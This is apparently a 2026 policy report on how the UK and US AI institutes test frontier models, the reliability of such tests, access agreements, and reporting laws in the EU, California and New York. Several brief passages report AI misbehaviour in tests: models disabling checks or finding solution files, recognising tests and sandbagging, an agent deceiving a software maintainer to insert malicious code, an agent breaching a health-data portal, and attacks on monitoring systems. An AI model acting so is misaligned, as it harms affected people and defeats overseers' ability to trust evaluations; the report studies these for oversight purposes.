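In the two institutes' joint assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32 in The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. No model had completed it before April. Defenders have more reason to care about that one success than about the model's rank, so comparing models by their averages can hide a warning.

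NIST posted both July assessments on its own website despite the June halt to CAISI's publications, so the halt evidently still allowed work on Chinese models. Congress may want more of this work, since the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

### What institutes rarely measure

Institutes pay little attention to effects on jobs. AISI says it studies social effects closely tied to what models can do, and leaves aside "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". In February 2026 it published a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI helps workers with common tasks. Ministers cannot tell from a productivity figure whether employers will hire fewer people or give the same staff more to do.

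Bias is another gap. AISI's list of posts, which goes back to early 2024, includes work on flattery, persuasion and emotional reliance, but has no entry devoted to discrimination in hiring, lending or policing. CAISI tests for one kind of political slant, and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Because that test covers only one party's messages, it cannot show whether American models have other political slants.

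Institutes also know relatively little about models that companies use only internally. A company might use such a model for months to write code or run experiments without planning to sell it. The risk depends on the model's ability, what the company lets it do and how closely the company watches it. In July 2026 UK AISI described early results from attacking the monitoring systems that developers use on their own agents, and said that problems remained unsolved. After its own incident that month, AISI warned that harm could come from capable agents exceeding their authority in internal research settings, as well as from people misusing public models.

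## How far the test results can be trusted

Requiring developers to submit their models for testing would help a government only if the tests were reliable. Current tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it lacks one. Institutes also have no agreed way to turn a test score into an estimate of risk.

### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

If the tester has ruled out cheating, a test result is a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that breaks into a test network is able to do so, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or more computing time.

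AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows the size of this effect by comparing results on the institute's hacking tasks at different token limits. One recent model had an 80% time horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, the same increase raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because when AISI described the suite in May 2026, its longest task took a person about 12 hours.

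AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's. A fixed token limit therefore cuts the model off on the longest tasks first, which are the ones that show how far its ability extends. No model completed The Last Ones, the 20-hour simulated attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget, so a low limit can understate progress from one model to the next. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A change of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

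Extra computing helps much more on some tests than on others. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports an average gain of only 0.3 points when the token budget rose from 16,000 to 10 million. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a tenfold increase in the budget added about 12 percentage points on average. Models seem to benefit most when they can check their own work, for example by running code. If a score stops rising as the budget grows, the tester has more reason to think the model is near its limit, although different tools might still raise the score.

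The software around the model can matter as much as the budget. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, with the benchmark's standard software. It scored 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. AISI's testers also often cannot fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose), but someone who had stolen its weights could.

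Other errors push scores up. In July 2026 the international network of institutes (NAAIMES) published its first guidance for testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It warns that models sometimes search for the answers online, disable the checks on their work, or find solution files left in the test environment. Testers can also inflate a score by adjusting their prompts on the same questions they use for the final result. The guidance tells them to set aside separate questions for the final result and not to look at those questions beforehand.

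Feedback can make a test easier than real life, too. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, a larger budget added 15.5 points when the software told models whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it did not. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, but a novice in a laboratory may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, even if they never mention the test in their written reasoning.

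### What ten attempts can show

Institutes often run a long test only ten times, so luck has a large effect on the result. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how large. It gives a range of plausible values for the true success rate, meaning the rate the tester would find after a very large number of attempts. For a model that succeeds in a share p of n attempts, the interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

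Setting z to 1.96 gives a 95% interval. If testers used this method many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The two middle rows are the results of Claude Mythos Preview and its newer version on The Last Ones. Their intervals overlap between 31% and 60%. The overlap does not prove that the versions were equally good, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. If both had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more successes would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The newer version also completed a second range that the older one had failed, which is better evidence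 of improvement.

A run of failures is just as easy to misread. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten on average will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time, and an attacker can keep trying until it succeeds.

The Wilson interval accounts only for chance variation within one test. It assumes that the attempts are independent, and it cannot show how the model would do on a different network. For time horizons, the choice of tasks adds a lot of uncertainty. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The researcher who explained the estimate wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that METR had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours. Their topics were public, so a developer could train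 for them, perhaps without meaning to. One reader replied that the long-run trend rests on six years of models and on similar results from other sets of tasks. That is a fair defence of the trend, but it does not make the estimate for any single model more precise.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test stops being useful for comparing models once the best ones pass nearly all of it. In August 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR then had. AISI's hacking tasks had reached a similar limit that spring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, so a later model could not score higher even if it were much more dangerous.

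A test's results begin to depend on the tester's statistical choices well before it reaches that point. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves (METR, 2026). The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of older models less.

Institutes can write harder tests, and METR did so in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's new results, and its full title warns that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the best models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

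METR also tested models on tasks that need judgment, and the models did much worse. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train models intensively on tasks that a computer can mark, such as coding and mathematics. Testers also prefer these tasks because they take little effort to mark. High scores on them may therefore overstate a model's ability at less clear-cut work.

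Harder tests also take longer to build and run, which is a problem when an institute has only a short period with a model before its release. Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range, took five months to build, so work on it had to begin long before the models arrived. Ten successful runs on that range at GPT-6 Astra's median time would take almost 18 days if done one after another. An institute can do the runs at the same time if it has enough computers, but good elicitation is harder to speed up because testers have to read the results of one round before they improve the next. NAAIMES advises testers to agree on their experiments, and even draft the report, before they receive the model.

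### Simulated and defended networks

Most cyber ranges leave out the people and software that would try to stop a real attack. Models also face no penalty for setting off alarms, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledges. A model can succeed on such a range with persistent, noisy attacks that might get it caught on a monitored network. AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

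*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) gives some idea of how much defenders matter. In its experiments, AI agents attacked several simulated networks with success rates of 41% to 100%, which fell to between 0% and 55% when other AI agents defended the networks. The defending agent kept the attacker out of all 15 machines on a simulated military network, but reduced the number of compromised machines by only 45% on a business network. The best model in these experiments, Claude Opus 4.6, was weaker than Mythos Preview on AISI's own range, so the figures may not hold for newer attackers or defenders.

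In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's results suggest, and that the difference is growing. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that apply METR's curve directly to the workplace. It is weaker evidence about danger, because a criminal with a thousand possible targets may need to succeed only once, whereas an employer needs reliable work.

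### Why a score is not a level of risk

Suppose the annual harm from AI-assisted hacking equals the number of attempted attacks, times the chance that each succeeds, times the average damage from a success. If a better model raises the chance of success from 30% to 60%, and nothing else changes, the expected harm doubles. If the developer's filters also prevent nine out of ten attempts, the expected harm falls to a fifth of its original level. A capability test helps to estimate only the chance of success, and only under the conditions of the test. To estimate the rest, a government needs to know who wants to attack, what they can get access to, and how well their targets can protect themselves.

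The link is even weaker in biology. Models beat experts on AISI's written questions, yet in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, novices who used AI were no more likely to finish the core tasks than those who did not. Nobody can say what score on a biology test corresponds to a given chance of an attack. Even if somebody could, ministers would still have to make a political decision about how much risk to accept in return for a model's benefits.

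The institutes have not agreed on how to make the connection. In February 2026 their network listed eight areas of agreement and five open questions, set out in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agree that testers should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, check transcripts for errors, and report how uncertain the results are. They also agree that policymakers should be able to understand the main findings and that tests should cover different languages and cultures.

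One open question is whether testers should use risk models, which are explicit accounts of how an ability could lead to real harm. The other open questions are what to test first when money and time are short, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and filters, rather than the model alone.

The July guidance turned some of the agreed principles into detailed instructions, but only for tests that a computer marks. It does not cover how to interpret results. It also omits safeguard tests, studies of how much a model helps people, and most of the problems specific to testing agents, which together make up much of the work that governments care about most. The network plans to address agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

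### Whether the law should wait

Some people conclude from these weaknesses that the science is too young to write into law. A statute can last for decades, but models have become too capable for important tests within months. A legal pass mark could also give false reassurance. If a law restricted any model that completed a certain attack in at least five of ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 60% would escape the restriction by luck about one time in six. A developer could also train its model to do badly on the official test.

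The opposite conclusion is that the science will mature only if institutes have guaranteed access and can test repeatedly. Several of the problems come from limited access, which leaves institutes with too few attempts, too little time and no chance to fine-tune the model. A government also needs a continuous series of results to see a trend, and a company that can refuse testing may do so for the model that matters most. In a related argument, Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that governments should protect their ability to restrain AI development now, because people understand that development so poorly that governments may not know when they have lost the ability. His argument supports caution more than it supports testing in particular, since poor tests might also miss the point at which that ability is lost.

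The science of testing can improve without compulsion. AISI measured the effect of computing budgets and built its hardest range without any legal power to demand a model. Compulsory access would not by itself supply defended networks, better timings of human experts, or evidence that connects scores with harm. The case for waiting is strong against attaching automatic penalties to a particular score, but much weaker against requiring developers to provide a model for testing, or to report their results along with the budget, tools and number of attempts behind them. A law can set standards for the quality of tests and leave the choice of test to people who can change it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already does something like this. NAAIMES notes that the code asks for valid, reproducible evaluations.

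## How institutes get access to models by agreement

An institute can test an open-weight model without asking anyone. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls and decides who may use the model, in what form and from what date. AISI and CAISI test closed models under voluntary agreements with the companies, so what they can find out depends on what each company agrees to provide.

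### Levels of access

The most limited kind of access is the interface that customers use. The tester sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, and the developer's filters may screen both. This is a good way to learn what a member of the public could get out of the product, or how long its safeguards hold against an expert. But a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have answered, so testing through this interface is a poor way to measure what the model can do. A tester may also need far more capacity than an ordinary customer, since ten attempts at one of AISI's simulated attacks, at up to 100 million tokens each, can use a billion tokens.

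Removing the safeguards usually takes two steps. Filters are separate programs that run alongside the model, so a developer can switch them off for a single account. The tendency to refuse comes from training and is part of the weights, so the developer has to supply another version of the model, such as one it never trained to refuse. If the developer removes only the filters, the tester will still run into refusals and may count them as failures. The version without refusal training may also differ in other abilities from the version the public will get, so a careful tester would run the most important tests on both.

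Developers often show customers only a summary of a model's written reasoning. A tester who can read the full text can look for signs that the model found the answer in a stray file, noticed that it was being tested, or considered doing badly on purpose. AISI's search for unprompted sandbagging relied on written reasoning of this kind, without which a tester would see only a wrong answer.

A developer can let a tester fine-tune a model while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The tester can then estimate how dangerous the model would become if someone stole and retrained it, and how easily retraining removes the safeguards. Fine-tuning can also expose hidden ability. If a model that scored badly does well after brief training on a few similar problems, it probably had the skill already, since a few examples are rarely enough to teach a difficult skill.

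A tester with a copy of the weights can do all of this and also study the network's internal activity. For example, the tester can tell the model in one prompt that it is being tested and in another that it is not, record the activity each time, and then check whether the "test" pattern appears during a real evaluation. A government with its own copy can also ask the model secret questions, such as ones about nuclear weapons, without sending them to a company's servers. The drawback for the developer is that somebody could steal any extra copy.

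The two institutes seem to work mainly between these extremes. Both have tested models without safeguards, but AISI's testers often cannot fine-tune them. The institutes' access is good enough to measure what a model does when asked to attack a network. It is less suited to finding out what someone who stole the model could make it do, or whether the model is hiding an ability.

### What is known about the agreements

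The British arrangements began in June 2023, when Rishi Sunak said that the leading laboratories had committed to give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes, according to Tech Monitor's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. The promise did not clearly cover testing before release, because priority access could mean only being among the first to get a model on release day. The Indian Express reported in October 2026 that AISI now has voluntary agreements with major developers, under which it receives models before deployment.

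The American institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. The agreements provide for testing before and after release, joint research and information sharing. Any improvements developers make as a result are voluntary. The institute described the terms as flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI.

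That flexibility means much depends on goodwill. CAISI's announcement contains no minimum testing period, list of models, rule about who may publish the results or notice period for leaving. An outsider cannot tell from it whether a company that withheld a model would be breaking its agreement. The government's decisions have affected publication at least as much as the companies' wishes, as the June halt to CAISI's publications showed.

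A company can keep a model from an institute without ending their agreement. After Anthropic left AISI out of its tests of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, AISI's director still wrote that the institute "maintains long-standing arrangements" with the major developers.

### From missed models to regular testing

In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was concerned by suggestions that the British institute had been unable to get the promised access to some developers' models for pre-deployment testing. It asked the government to name any developer that had refused.

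Access then improved. In late 2024, both institutes tested new Anthropic and OpenAI models before release. AISI had tested more than 30 systems by the end of 2025, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Companies stood to gain from this because skilled testers found faults that they could fix before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described AISI's work with developers the same way when the trends report came out, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

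These totals show that voluntary testing can become routine, but they are a poor measure of its coverage. CAISI may have evaluated some models several times, so its total may be higher than the number of models it tested. Neither total comes with a count of the models that the institute asked for and did not get. An institute that tested 30 of the 32 leading models would have covered 94% of them but could still have missed the two most dangerous. The totals also don't show how long each test lasted or what level of access the developer allowed. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget according to the Associated Press, so it probably could not study every model at length.

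### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for early government access (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". The director consults other officials and applies a threshold based on the classified test. That test measures only hacking, so a model that was unusually good at biology but weak at hacking would not qualify. The designers of the scheme must consult several officials, including the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

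Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government jointly choose these organisations, which get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. A company that planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October could give government testers access from 1 September.

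An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, the blogger Zvi reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the change a very small concession and asked what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. They could at least run existing tests and warn the people who defend important networks, though they could not build a test as elaborate as Zero Energy in that time.

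Neil Chilson, a technology-policy analyst, thought the shorter period gave developers more certainty. But he pointed out that the order sets no firm deadline for the government to decide whether a model is covered or to advise on which partners may have it. Waiting for both answers could delay a developer by much more than 30 days. The order creates no enforceable rights, so the developer could not sue under it over the delay.

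The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also leaves intact agencies' powers under other laws, such as the export controls the government used in 2026 to block two Anthropic models.

### The August framework

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that officials finished the voluntary framework by the deadline at the start of August. The White House kept the document private. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the hacking threshold is classified, and officials share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

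On 4 August, officials discussed the framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies agreed to it. But Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements after the meeting. Both accounts could be right if the companies agreed informally.

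Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. It reportedly applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, although one of Nolan's sources said neither condition had a clear definition. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. They want a version of the model as close as possible to the one the company will launch, rather than an early checkpoint.

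Testing a late version of a model gives a more accurate measurement, because a model can improve a good deal between checkpoints, as Claude Mythos Preview did between two of AISI's tests. But by then the company may have been using the model internally for months, and the company has less time to fix whatever the testers find.

The submitted model reportedly stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean that the company's own staff would have only limited use of the model during the review, which would significantly restrict internal deployment. The phrase could also refer to government employees who handle the submitted copy, which would make it an ordinary precaution against theft. The framework's text might settle the question, but the White House had still not released it in September,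 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments that the law firm Crowell & Moring summarises in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use for dangers in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry. It also promises an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor and board oversight. None of these commitments gives government testers access to a model.

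The list of signatories also differs from CAISI's list of partners. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord alongside Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but was not one of the six.

In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role government testing would play if companies were also setting up their own evaluations and hiring outside evaluators. The companies can limit what those evaluators see, or stop using them.

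Officials and the signatories set a timetable on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

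### Washington asks to go first

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and gave access only to approved partners. ITPro reported that American bodies similar to AISI had tested the model before release, but AISI had not. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

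On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The day before Politico's report, Australian officials had disclosed that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health-data portal in June.

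A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Bloomberg called the request a change of policy, but the American official said it had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If the official was right, the policy still allowed AISI to test Astra before release, perhaps because the American review of that model finished early.

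The request meant the two companies had to choose between disappointing a long-standing partner and annoying their own government. It is unclear whether the request was why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* stated this as fact, while Mint said only that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. The Greek news site enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reported that Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible. The statement suggests that the government had some say in who received the model, but it does not show that officials singled out AISI.

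The effect on AISI would have varied by model. Once a company puts a model on general sale, AISI can use it as a customer, and loses only early access and the version without safeguards. Mythos 5.1 was not on general sale, so AISI could not test it at all.

British ministers spent the following weeks lobbying. Narayan raised the matter with American officials and developers at the United Nations in New York and at a meeting that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. On 12 October he announced that Britain had "retain[ed] access" to the most powerful models before their release, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Bloomberg described this as a reversal of American policy. By saying "retain", Narayan avoided conceding that Britain had lost any access, and ministers never confirmed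 a wider loss.

Narayan said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The September request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his announcement does not show that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it tested with the safeguards off, are better evidence that OpenAI was cooperating again or had never stopped.

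Six weeks passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and Narayan's announcement. If hacking ability kept improving at the rate AISI estimated in February, the best models' time horizon would have grown by about a fifth in those weeks. AISI could quickly close a gap of that size, as long as it eventually got the missing models.

On the day of Narayan's speech, The Information reported that three senior officials from the American centre would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Under this plan, Cairncross's office, which made the September request for American testers to go first, would also help to direct some of those testers.

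### How free developers are to refuse

No American law requires developers to sign an agreement with CAISI or to use the August framework. But the federal government buys AI and controls its export, so companies have reasons to cooperate. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts cited by Zvi, expected that companies would have to take part if they wanted federal business. Zvi went further and called the scheme effectively a licensing requirement.

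Meta's case suggests that a large company could stay out of these agreements for a while, but not without attracting official attention. Most of its main rivals were already submitting models when the White House publicly urged it to join in June 2026 (Hale, 2026, *We hope to sign the agreement soon*).

This makes the record of cooperation hard to interpret. A developer that hands over a model may value the testing, want government contracts or fear an export ban, and the number of completed evaluations doesn't show which. Cooperation has also carried relatively little risk for developers, because neither institute can block a release and no test score automatically triggers a restriction. Developers' behaviour so far is weak evidence of what they would do if a bad result could keep a valuable model off the market.

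## What existing laws already require developers to report

Developers can decline to sign an agreement with AISI or CAISI, but several governments, though not Britain's, now legally require some developers to hand over information. California, New York and Illinois require documents. The EU can also demand access to the model itself, and Chinese regulators test models before the public may use them.

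### The American attempt of 2023 and 2024

The US federal government made the first attempt to require reporting with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Biden relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry to judge whether it can support national defence.

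The Commerce Department sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Major AI developers and computing providers had answered it by September, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. In a draft rule published in the Federal Register (2024), the department then proposed replacing the single survey with permanent quarterly reporting.

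The rule would have covered any American company or person who planned to train a model within six months using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It would also have covered anyone acquiring a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that speed, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the training threshold in about 12 days. Commerce thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

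A company would have had to send the Commerce Department a short notice on fixed dates four times a year. The notice due on 15 April, for example, would have listed everything planned up to 15 October. Commerce would then have sent detailed questions about the company's training plans, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them from theft, and the results of its red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. Commerce wanted to know, among other things, whether those tests had shown that a model could help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities or copy itself. The company would have had 30 days to answer.

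The draft rule contained no penalty of its own, but wilful refusal to supply information under the Defense Production Act is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The draft also gave the government no right to test a model. The Act does allow officials to inspect a company's records, "premises or property", but nobody established whether this power would cover running experiments on a model.

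AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) recorded that the rule was still only a proposal in November 2024. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the order on which it was based. The rule's most useful feature was that developers would have had to tell the government about a very large training run before it began, and no later American law has copied this.

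### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can add models below this threshold, and a provider whose model exceeds it can argue that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk.

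The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing budgets in advance, the notice could arrive during training. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and to assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU. The provider must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

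A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 explains how a company can meet these duties. A company that signs it promises to give the AI Office a safety report on each new model by the time the model goes on the market. The code also sets deadlines for meeting the "undue delay" requirement. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health.

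Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Meta must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and the Commission warned that companies outside the code could expect more requests for information.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them against providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

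The Commission now has three main powers. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a provider. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require access to the model through the developer's interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under Article 93, it can require a provider to reduce a risk, and in the most serious cases to restrict the model or take it off the market.

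A provider that breaks these rules, gives misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The Commission began with the mildest of these powers and sent requests for information in late August 2026. A formal request under Article 91 must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for false answers. The Commission learns more this way about how a company tested its model, but it is still relying on tests the company ran itself.

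The Act is also weaker on models that a company uses only internally, because most of its duties depend on a model being placed on the European market. Under the code, signatories are asked to describe how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, which partly fills the gap. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that neither the code nor California's law specifies which facts about internal deployment a developer must disclose.

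### California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

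The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risk, what results would concern them, how they would respond and how they protect model weights. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the part outside evaluators played. Developers write their own frameworks but are legally bound to follow them. They can change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

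The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

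Under a separate requirement for internal deployment, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary every three months of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. It may choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. At the rate AISI estimated in February, models' hacking time horizon would grow by more than half in the three months between summaries.

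Charnock and colleagues suggest that a useful summary could state which tasks a developer gives its internal models, whether they typically run for minutes or days without human steering, and what share of changes to its training software a human expert reviews. It could also describe how the developer has tried to defeat its own monitoring. None of this is compulsory at present, so a company could probably meet its duty by sending California a few general paragraphs.

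A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury.

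A model deceiving its own developer also counts if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The incident in July, when an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project during AISI's tests, would probably not count, because the agent deceived the project's maintainer, not Anthropic, and AISI found no real-world harm.

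The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from large developers. A smaller company above the computing threshold still has to report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but it faces no civil penalty under the law if it doesn't. The law gives the state no power to test models. It does protect employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general or federal authorities, which gives the state a source of information besides the company's official account.

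### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The two laws have the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same definition of an incident.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical in California and New York, but the wording differs slightly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which could make a vague framework easier to challenge there.

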